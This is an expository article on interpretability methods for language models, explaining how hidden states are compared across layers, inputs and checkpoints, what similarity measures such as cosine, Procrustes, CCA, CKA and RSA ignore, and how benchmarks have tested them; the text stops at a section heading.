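# Comparing hidden states across layers: what similarity and drift show about a language model's knowledge

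## What is being compared when hidden states are compared?

A language model turns a text into lists of numbers and rewrites those lists many times before it predicts the next word. Each list is a vector, and the vector for one piece of text after a given stage of the computation is a hidden state. Researchers compare hidden states to learn, for example, at what depth a model works out an answer, whether it handles a sentence and its translation alike, or whether further training has damaged something it had learned. The result is usually a score, and many papers base claims about what the model knows on that score. Which claims the score can support depends on which vectors were compared.

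### From a text to a matrix

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. "The capital of France is" makes five tokens in most models, not counting the marker that many of them add at the front. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays out the resulting vectors in a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Its example is Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 coordinates. With one more row for the starting vectors, the five tokens fill 175 cells, or 448,000 numbers.

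Neither part of a layer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out for the Llama and Qwen models. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and let $a_{\ell+1}$ and $m_{\ell+1}$ be the attention and feed-forward outputs of the next layer. Then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_{\ell+1} + m_{\ell+1}$$

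This running sum is called the residual stream, and the amount that one layer adds, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, is that layer's update. After the last layer, an output head converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The state after layer 20 is the state after layer 19 plus one update, and this overlap strongly affects similarity scores between neighbouring layers.

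Chatbots and most other text generators are also causal, meaning that attention at a token draws only on that token and the ones before it. In the France prompt, the vectors at "The", "capital" and "of" would therefore be the same if the prompt continued with "Japan" instead. The vector at "France" can hold facts about France, but the later word "is" doesn't affect it. The model predicts "Paris" from the vector at "is".

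Researchers run many texts through the model, keep one vector from each and stack the vectors into a matrix. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this matrix, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. A hundred capital-city prompts in Gemma-3-4B give a 100 by 2,560 matrix at each layer. A similarity measure takes two such matrices and returns a score. Their rows must correspond, so row 7 in both matrices must come from the same text or from two texts that someone deliberately paired.

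### One vector per text

An input of five tokens has five vectors at each layer, but the matrix holds only one vector per input, so the five must be reduced to one, which is called pooling. Most studies either keep the last token's vector or average over all the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives the usual reasons for each choice. The last token's vector can serve as a summary because it incorporates information from the earlier tokens. An average weights all tokens equally, so it preserves a signal present in many tokens but dilutes one present in only a few.

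Comparing the vectors at the last word can give a different result from comparing averages over all the words, even for a five-word prompt. The vectors at "is" in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" may differ a good deal, since the next word should be Paris in one and Tokyo in the other. But three of the five vectors in each average are identical across the two prompts, which tends to raise the similarity score regardless of the capitals.

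Experiments on pooling give mixed results. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) tried 19 pooling rules on three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens, and measured how well a simple classifier could then identify passages with a given quality, such as an academic tone. The best rule, a hierarchical scheme over windows of tokens, scored 0.7799, compared with 0.7640 for the last token, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For moderately difficult qualities, the gap grew to between 0.042 and 0.113. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested ways to find the faulty step in an AI agent's work. In one set-up, using the average found the step 39% of the time, and using the last token found it 29% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the final token's state mostly reflects what comes next. For sentiment, however, *Do Probing and Steering Favor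 the Same Directions* (2026) found no significant difference between the average and the last token.

Causal attention accounts for part of this. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave image captions to Qwen3-14B and checked whether captions of similar-looking images got similar vectors. Averaging the vectors over the prompt did no better than using a late prompt token, because the vectors of early tokens can't include information from later ones. Averaging over 128 tokens generated in response did better than using any single token, and its agreement score was 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt average.

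A tone that runs through a whole passage therefore survives averaging, and detecting it may even require averaging. If the model retrieves a fact at one position, it is probably better to look for the fact there, which for the France prompt means at "France" or "is". Agarwal notes that published work on steering models through their hidden states typically uses one pooling rule without trying others, so two papers can report different results for the same layer simply because they pooled differently.

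### Across layers, across inputs, across checkpoints

"Similarity across layers" can refer to at least three quantities, which are easy to confuse because each is plotted as a curve against layer depth.

One comparison is between two layers on the same input, such as the vector at "is" after layer 19 and again after layer 20. The text and the weights are the same, so the whole difference is layer 20's update. This layer-to-layer change is the natural place to look for the moment of recall. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers rank frequent words highest as a statistical guess, and that later layers replace them with words that fit the context. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that a key part of the step from country to capital reduces to a simple additive update, typically from the feed-forward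 part. So in some models an update supplies the capital, but it is much less clear whether a similarity score can distinguish that update from all the others. *CrossHallu* (2026) shows how much can be read into such scores. It computes the cosine similarity of consecutive layers (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 when they point the same way) and suggests that sharp drops near the end may mark a hallucination, a fluent answer with no basis.

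Another comparison keeps the layer fixed and changes the text. For example, one could compare the vectors for the France prompt and its Spanish version, "La capital de Francia es", after layer 20. *LinguaMap* (2026) does this at every layer for English and other languages, using vectors averaged over tokens. A high score suggests that the model treats the two sentences alike at that depth. It does not show what layer 20 itself did, since the two vectors could have become alike at layer 5.

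How similarity changes with depth depends on which tokens are compared. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found that their average cosine similarity hardly changes with depth, staying at about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had reported that similarity in Llama rises with depth, but they compared tokens within one prompt. Attention mixes those tokens together layer by layer, so the two results are compatible.

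In the remaining case, the text and the layer stay fixed and the weights change. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. One can run "The capital of France is" through an early and a late checkpoint and compare the vectors at "is" after layer 20. The difference between them is representation drift. Open models make this comparison practical. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracks facts across checkpoints of OLMo-7B, which were saved every 500 steps in the first part of training, and *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses 105 checkpoints that run from early training to the finished assistant. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) trains an English-only model on other languages and uses the cosine between each English sentence's old and new vectors to measure how well the model retains English. Training changes all the layers at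 once, so drift at layer 20 includes the effects of changes in the 19 layers below.

The word "drift" adds to the confusion. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses it for the change in a concept's vector across the layers of a single trained model. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and made-up concepts gave the same values, so the paper attributes the change to the residual stream rather than to the concepts.

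Some studies deliberately combine comparisons. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measures the similarity between languages at each layer in several versions of a model, including ones trained to forget certain facts. This design is reasonable, and it rightly cautions in a footnote that layer-wise similarity does not directly measure knowledge retrieval.

### Expressed, decodable and used knowledge

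"The model knows the capital of France" can mean three things, and researchers test them with different tools.

Expressed knowledge is what the model answers correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces the standard test to Petroni and colleagues (2019), who counted a fact as known if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model can complete one wording correctly and fail on a paraphrase. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs each correct answer with plausible wrong ones (Paris with London, Paris with New York) and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. If the method ranks Paris above nine wrong cities out of ten, the score is 0.9. The method may use either the model's output token probabilities or its hidden states.

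To use the hidden states, researchers train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts some property from them while the model itself stays fixed. Decodable knowledge is what a probe can read from the hidden states. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe scored higher than any method based on output probabilities, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for a Gemma model and only 14% for a Llama model. A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give the words random labels and see how well the probe still does.

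Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models judged validity by answering yes or no. The gap between their output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases well (0.887) without a probe or any training. This suggests that some of what probes find reaches the output scores and is lost only when the model chooses a word.

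The logit lens reads hidden states without training anything. It applies the model's own output head to an intermediate state to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. For example, "Paris" might become the top prediction at "is" some layers before the end. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. Those layers do add something, and *PatchLens* (2026) warns that they may overwrite the top word, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word.

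Used knowledge is the knowledge that the model's answers depend on. Researchers test for it by changing or removing part of the computation and seeing how the output changes. Csordás and colleagues, for example, skip a layer by passing its input directly to the next layer. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B five worked examples followed by "Q: France / A:", which it completes with Paris. They then replaced the vector at "France" with the vector from the same prompt about Japan, and the answer became Tokyo. This kind of replacement succeeded in 99% of country–capital cases at the best layer. It stops working after about layer 21 because the relevant information from the country token has already reached the later tokens.

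The same study gives a clear example of decodable knowledge that the model does not use. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is readable in its hidden states both at "Dallas" and at the position where it answers. Across questions of this type, swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time, but the model did not use the same information at the answer position.

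"Used" sometimes has a weaker sense. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) calls information "used" if the model's output head exposes it at a given layer. This is closer to a logit lens reading and involves no intervention.

### From a score to a claim about knowledge

Suppose the cosine similarity between hidden states from consecutive layers at the token "is" drops sharply at layer 20 of a model, and a researcher concludes that layer 20 recalls the capital of France. That conclusion depends on four inferences: from the score to the geometry of the states, from the geometry to the information the states contain, from that information to how the model uses it, and from that use to what the model knows.

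The score measures geometry, and here it means that layer 20's update turned the vector through a larger angle than the neighbouring layers' updates did. Even this description of the geometry is incomplete, because every measure ignores some kinds of change.

Drawing conclusions about information from geometry requires a link between the two. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves one for CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares whole matrices and scores how far two representations agree on which inputs resemble which. Linear CKA equals a normalised average, over many possible targets, of how well the best penalised linear readouts of each target from the two matrices agree. Similar geometry therefore does imply similar decodable information, on average. But the average gives no target special weight,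 and "which city is the capital" is one target among very many, so two layers could score high overall and still disagree about capitals. A high score also doesn't identify the shared information. The single cosine in the example is weaker evidence still. The turn at layer 20 might add information about Paris, or only the expectation that a proper noun comes next.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity scores cannot show that a system uses the information in its states. The paper distinguishes states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. Linear probes and representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA, provide evidence of the second kind of state, because they measure a potential for use. Showing actual use requires causal evidence, usually from an intervention, although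 Baker and colleagues allow that one can sometimes infer use from how behaviour changes when the inputs change.

The last step, from use to knowledge, is partly a matter of definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent something: it carries the information, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A street map meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who cannot use the information on it. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations amount to knowledge, and Baker and colleagues point out that philosophers generally require more than a true representation, such as a justification for it. Harding (2023), as summarised in *Standards for Belief Representations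 in LLMs* (2024), adds that a state must be capable of misrepresenting. A model that consistently named Sydney as the capital of Australia could depend on an internal state in the same way that another model depends on the state behind "Canberra". An intervention would show that both models use these states, but we would have to check their answers against the world to learn which model was right.

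## Which similarity measures are used, and what does each ignore?

Suppose a single rotation turned every hidden state after layer 19 by 90 degrees to produce the hidden states after layer 20. The cosine similarity between the two layers would be 0, and their CKA would be 1. Both scores would be correct, because CKA ignores this rotation and cosine similarity doesn't. The changes a measure ignores are called its invariances. Nearly every measure has some, so choosing a measure means deciding in advance which changes to the vectors don't matter.

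The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than thirty measures, but a handful account for most work on language models. A toy case small enough to work by hand shows how they differ. Take four prompts whose hidden states have only two coordinates: (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Call this matrix $X$ and compare it with three altered copies:

- rotated by 90 degrees: (0,1), (0,−1), (−1,0), (1,0)
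- stretched tenfold along the first axis: (10,0), (−10,0), (0,1), (0,−1)
- shifted by 3 along the first axis: (4,0), (2,0), (3,1), (3,−1)

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the two matrices being compared, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are their $i$-th rows, and $n$ is the number of inputs.

### Comparing row by row

The simplest approach takes each input's vector in $X$, compares it with the same input's vector in $Y$, and averages the results. With cosine similarity this gives

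$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the length of every vector. The rotated copy scores 0 because each vector is at right angles to its original. The stretched copy scores 1, but only because all four points lie on the axes. The same stretch would move a point at (1,1) to (10,1), giving a cosine of 0.77. In the shifted copy, the four cosines are 1, −1, 0.32 and 0.32, which average 0.16, even though the points have not moved relative to one another.

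Euclidean distance, $\|x_i-y_i\|$, ignores nothing, because any change to one matrix alone alters it. Between consecutive layers, it equals the length of the update. The rotation moves each point by 1.41, the stretch moves the points by 9, 9, 0 and 0, and the shift moves each by 3. The distance has no upper limit, so a value of 3 is hard to interpret without the vectors' lengths.

Row-by-row comparison requires vectors of equal width, and it only makes sense if each coordinate plays the same role in both matrices. Either condition can fail, even within one model. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activity at 11 sites in every layer, including the queries, keys and values inside attention, and the width can differ between sites. It uses CKA, which only requires that the rows of both matrices correspond to the same inputs in the same order.

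### Rotating first: orthogonal Procrustes

If the axes of $X$ and $Y$ might not correspond, one can look for the rotation that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$ and measure the distance that remains. Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which for a diagonal matrix with positive entries is just the sum of the diagonal. $Q$ may also include reflections. The distance by itself responds to shifts and to overall scale. Most users remove both beforehand by subtracting the mean vector from each matrix and dividing by $\|\cdot\|_F$. What remains is easy to turn into a similarity between 0 and 1:

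$$\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

The rotated and shifted copies both score 1. The stretched copy scores lower because no rotation can undo a stretch along one axis. For this copy, $X^\top Y$ is diagonal with entries 20 and 2, so the numerator is 22. The denominator is $2\times\sqrt{202}\approx 28.4$, which gives a similarity of 0.77.

### Allowing any linear change: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

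Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) permits much more than rotation. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a further pair uncorrelated with the one before, and so on. This produces a list of correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots,\rho_p$, where $p$ is the width of the narrower matrix, and the usual score is their mean:

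$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

Some authors average the squares instead. Since the weights can be anything, CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, meaning any reversible mix of rotating, stretching and shearing. All three copies of the four points therefore score 1.

There is a reasonable argument for ignoring invertible linear transformations, which Klabunde and colleagues credit in their survey to Raghu and colleagues. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ gives the same output if one transforms the input by an invertible matrix $A$ and the weights by $A^{-1}$. Since the network behaves the same in both cases, perhaps the measure should treat them as identical.

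*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raised two objections to measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations, such as CCA. First, stretching a representation affects training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar high-variance directions, so the relative sizes of directions carry information. Second, the paper proves that when representations have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank. With the hundred capital-city prompts and Gemma-3-4B's 2,560 coordinates, CCA would score any two layers at 1, even if random numbers replaced one of them.

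Two variants of CCA are meant to limit the influence of unimportant directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first uses principal component analysis to rank the directions in a matrix by variance. It keeps just enough of the top directions to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and applies CCA to those. In the stretched copy, the first axis holds 200/202 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA drops the second axis and bases its score of 1 on the first alone. SVCCA ignores rotation, shift and overall scale. Unlike CCA, it does not ignore every linear transformation, because stretching can change which directions it keeps.

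Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations and takes a weighted mean:

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$, and $x_j$ here means the $j$-th column of $X$. A correlation therefore counts for more if its direction accounts for much of the original matrix. The weights come only from $X$, so swapping the two matrices can change the score. Each weight is also a sum of absolute values, one per coordinate, so rotating $X$ changes the weights. Our three copies still score 1 because every correlation is 1, whatever the weights.

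### Comparing patterns of similarity: CKA and RSA

Centred kernel alignment avoids matching coordinates at all. It first centres each matrix and then computes the dot product of every pair of inputs within it, which yields two $n\times n$ tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine between those tables, read as two long lists of numbers. An identity that Kornblith and colleagues use gives the same value from the columns:

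$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Rotating all the inputs together doesn't change their dot products, centring removes any shift, and the denominator removes overall scale. The rotated and shifted copies therefore score 1. For the stretched copy, the numerator is $20^2+2^2=404$ and the denominator is the product of $\sqrt{8}\approx2.83$ and $\sqrt{40004}\approx200$, so CKA is 0.71. Stretching a thousandfold would hardly lower it further, because the value approaches $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.707.

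CKA counts the directions with the highest variance most, as one can see by breaking each matrix into its principal directions. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be proportional to the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th direction, and let $u_X^i$ record where each input falls along that direction, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

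Removing the $\lambda$ terms from the numerator and dividing by the number of directions would give the mean squared version of CCA. CKA multiplies each match by the variances of the two directions, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. If one direction has ten times the standard deviation of another in both matrices, agreement along it therefore counts 10,000 times as much in CKA. It counts 100 times as much in the Procrustes similarity, and the two directions count equally in CCA.

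CKA and Procrustes similarity can stay high even when a layer loses information in a low-variance direction. For example, we can keep the first coordinates of the stretched points and replace their second coordinates, 0, 0, 1 and −1, with the unrelated pattern 1, 1, −1 and −1. The third and fourth prompts then have identical vectors, so no probe could tell them apart. Between the stretched points and the changed points, CKA is still above 0.999 and Procrustes similarity is 0.99. Mean CCA is 0.5 because one of its two correlations has fallen to 0. If the name of a capital were encoded in a low-variance direction, a layer could lose it completely and CKA would barely change. This is a practical concern for language models because a few outlier dimensions often hold much of the variance.

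CCA has the opposite weakness. It gives a direction that holds only noise the same weight as the direction that dominates the representation.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, also compares tables of pairwise similarities but leaves more to the user. One picks an inner function to compare the inputs within each matrix and an outer function to compare the resulting tables:

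$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=s_{\text{out}}\big(v(S_X),\,v(S_Y)\big)$$

The inner function produces the tables $S_X$ and $S_Y$, and $v$ lists a table's entries, counting each pair of inputs once. The original version used ordinary correlation as the inner function and rank correlation as the outer function, but Euclidean distance is also a common inner function.

The inner function can determine the RSA score. With Euclidean distances and rank correlation, the stretched copy scores 0. The third and fourth points are 2 apart in both $X$ and the copy, but that distance ties for the longest in $X$ and is the shortest in the copy. With cosine as the inner function, the same copy scores 1. Reports of an RSA score should therefore state both the inner and outer functions.

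### Comparing neighbourhoods

The last common measure asks only which inputs lie closest together. For each input $i$, it lists the $k$ nearest other inputs in each matrix, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and calculates the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

Many papers call this mutual nearest neighbours, and some divide the number of shared neighbours by $k$ instead. The measure ignores everything except which prompts are in each neighbour list, so clusters of prompts could drift far apart without affecting the score as long as each prompt kept its neighbours. As with RSA, the score depends on how nearness is defined. With $k=2$, the stretched copy scores 1 if cosine defines the neighbours and 0.67 if Euclidean distance does.

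All the measures so far, except partly neighbour lists, compare positions in the surrounding space. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) argue that this can miss the geometry that matters. For example, a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up have equal distances along the surface, yet Procrustes and CKA score them as very different. They are more worried about the reverse error, because common measures gave high similarity to networks trained in the rich and lazy learning regimes, which are known to compute differently. In the lazy regime, a network fits its task while hardly changing its internal features. Their alternative compares how each network locally stretches the surface on which the inputs lie. It requires the network's derivatives as well as its hidden states, and they tested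 it on image, recurrent and diffusion models, not text generators.

### When should a measure ignore rotation?

When two models are trained separately from different random weights, coordinate 5 in one has nothing to do with coordinate 5 in the other. Kornblith and colleagues note that if a network's random starting weights favour no direction, training with a fixed rotation applied to the hidden states yields the same range of outcomes as training without it. A rotation between two such models therefore comes from their random starting weights. Row cosine would be close to meaningless for comparing them, and a measure that ignores rotation, such as Procrustes or CKA, is the right choice.

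Rotation matters when comparing layers of one model, because they all write to the same residual stream and later layers read from it with fixed weights. Suppose layer 30 responds to a direction that stands for "the answer is a city". If layer 20 rotated every vector by 90 degrees, layer 30 would read something else along that direction. The rotation would also require a large update, 1.41 times as long as the vector itself. A measure that ignores rotation would show no change. Klabunde and colleagues similarly point out in their survey that it makes no sense to treat rotated versions of word vectors as equivalent when their axes run between fixed opposites such as "bright" and "dark".

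The right similarity measure also depends on the kind of knowledge being studied. A linear probe trained afresh at each layer does equally well before and after a rotation, so a study of decodable information can ignore rotation even within one model, but a study of what later layers could use must account for it. Checkpoints from one training run are an intermediate case, because a later checkpoint inherits its axes from an earlier one, but training could in principle rotate the hidden states together with the weights applied to them and leave the output unchanged.

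Computing both kinds of measure gives an estimate of how much rotation occurs between the layers of a real model. In *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024), the plain cosine between each layer and the last one followed the same trend as CKA for a small image transformer trained on two standard image collections, and the paper concludes that cosine is sufficient. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (2024) instead applies cosine, CKA and mutual nearest neighbours to the same layers, citing the continuing debate over which measures are valid.

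Cosine and CKA can give different results for the same layers. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied five transformers pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, computing linear CKA and mean row cosine for every pair of layers. In two of the models, TabICL and TabICLv2, which each have 12 layers in the part they examined, CKA stayed high across most of the depth while cosine fell markedly between distant layers. They conclude that the relations among the inputs survived while the individual vectors changed direction. A researcher who looked only at CKA would have seen little change, even though 83.8% of TabICLv2's movement from layer to layer, measured along the main directions of variance, took place in the last quarter of the steps.

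Rotation is only one possible cause of that pattern. The study centred the vectors for CKA but not for cosine, so adding the same vector to every input's hidden state would also lower cosine and leave CKA unchanged, as in the shifted copy of the four points. Subtracting each layer's mean before computing cosines would distinguish the two explanations.

### How researchers have tested the measures

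A similarity measure's formula determines its invariances, but only experiments can show which invariances suit real networks. Those experiments need a pair of representations whose true similarity is known, and researchers have found several ways to approximate that.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random weights. They reasoned that each layer in one copy should resemble the same layer in another copy more than any other layer, so they counted how often each similarity measure picked the matching layer. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time. PWCCA did so 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine layers. Two versions of CCA scored 1.4% and 10.6%, and two versions of SVCCA scored 9.9% and 15.1%. This result did much to make CKA the standard measure.

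The paper's appendix repeats the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens, and linear CKA loses its advantage there. With vectors taken from the residual stream, it found the matching layer 73.6% of the time, compared with 87.0% for PWCCA and 95.2% for the mean squared version of CCA. The best score, 98.1%, went to a form of CKA that replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance. The 99.3% figure does not come from this transformer test, so it is poor evidence for using linear CKA on language models. CCA did miss one pattern in the transformers, because it ignores the relative scale of coordinates, which differs between the attention and feed-forward parts.

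*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrows two criteria for a good similarity measure from statistical testing. Specificity means that the measure responds little to changes that don't matter, and sensitivity means that it responds to changes that do. The paper works mainly with BERT, an early Google language model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates.

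One test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any layer in its own model. Measured by CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than to layers three steps away in the same model. With Procrustes, the same was true for layers four or five steps away.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once the distance exceeded the typical distance between two random starts. CKA reached that point only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached it with about 85% deleted (accuracy 70%), and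 PWCCA with about 55% deleted (accuracy 75%). This is the same effect as in the four-point example with the damaged second axis, but in a real language model.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitions with a numerical benchmark. They collected representations that differed in depth, random seed or deleted components, and checked whether those farther from the best one also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for text, where 1 is perfect agreement.

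| What varied, and the accuracy it was compared with | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start; probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start; probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning; accuracy on unusual inputs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds in both training stages; test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
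| Seeds in both training stages; test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it was never far behind the best measure. However, its average over all the text tests was only slightly higher, at 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. The last two rows matter more, because all three measures did badly when the models differed in ways that a probe on ordinary inputs would not detect. The third row also complicates the idea of specificity, since some of the differences between random seeds affected behaviour, and PWCCA's reaction to them was partly justified.

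*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as models differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three others use groups of models that were deliberately trained differently, and a good measure should score models in the same group as more alike. The groups differ in whether they learn from correct or random labels, whether their training data contains a planted shortcut to the answer, or how much that data is artificially varied. The final test checks whether similarity declines as two layers of the same model get further apart.

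No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Its first place for language came from consistent scores rather than excellent ones, as the results for BERT on film reviews show. Higher values are better in every column.

| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Varied data | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
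| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

CKA is not the sole best measure on any test. PWCCA orders the layers of one model perfectly but is the worst of the six on every other test, so a measure can work well for comparing layers within a model and poorly for comparing models. PWCCA's perfect score also calls for some caution, because the test assumes that distant layers differ more, which many layer studies are trying to find out.

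Data preparation mattered about as much as the formula. On random labels, Procrustes scored 0.86 without dividing by overall size and 0.49 with that normalisation. In that experiment, the size of the vectors held information about how the models had been trained, and normalising removed it. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation as the default for language, and note that researchers often choose a measure without giving a reason.

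These tests are a limited guide to current systems. The largest language model in any of them was SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on text comes from BERT, which is not a causal model. ReSi took its vectors from the final hidden layer except in the layer-order test, so it offers little guidance on the middle layers, which most claims about recall concern.

### What each measure ignores

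The table lists the changes each measure ignores and its scores on the four points. A score of 1 means the measure cannot distinguish the altered copy from the original, except for Euclidean distance, where 0 means the two are identical.

| Measure | What it ignores | Rotated | Stretched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row cosine | The length of each vector | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Euclidean distance (mean) | Nothing | 1.41 | 4.5 | 3 |
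| Procrustes similarity, centred and normalised | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| CCA | Shift and every invertible linear change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale, and the directions it discards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Shift and overall scale; other linear changes affect only its weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale, and in practice most low-variance directions | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
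| RSA, with Euclidean distances and rank correlation | Rotation, reflection, shift, overall scale, and the size of distances beyond their order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, with cosine and $k=2$ | Rotation, reflection, the length of each vector, and everything beyond the neighbour lists | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

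## Why do neighbouring layers nearly always look alike?

The hidden state for a token usually points in almost the same direction after layer 20 as it did after layer 19. Csordás and colleagues found very high cosines, often close to 1, between all neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They attribute the high cosines to anisotropy, a tendency of all hidden states to point in similar directions, but addition alone can produce them. A hidden state is a running sum of updates, so the sums after layers 19 and 20 share all but one term and look alike even if the last update is entirely new. A high cosine between neighbouring layers therefore doesn't show that the later layer does very little.

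### What addition alone produces

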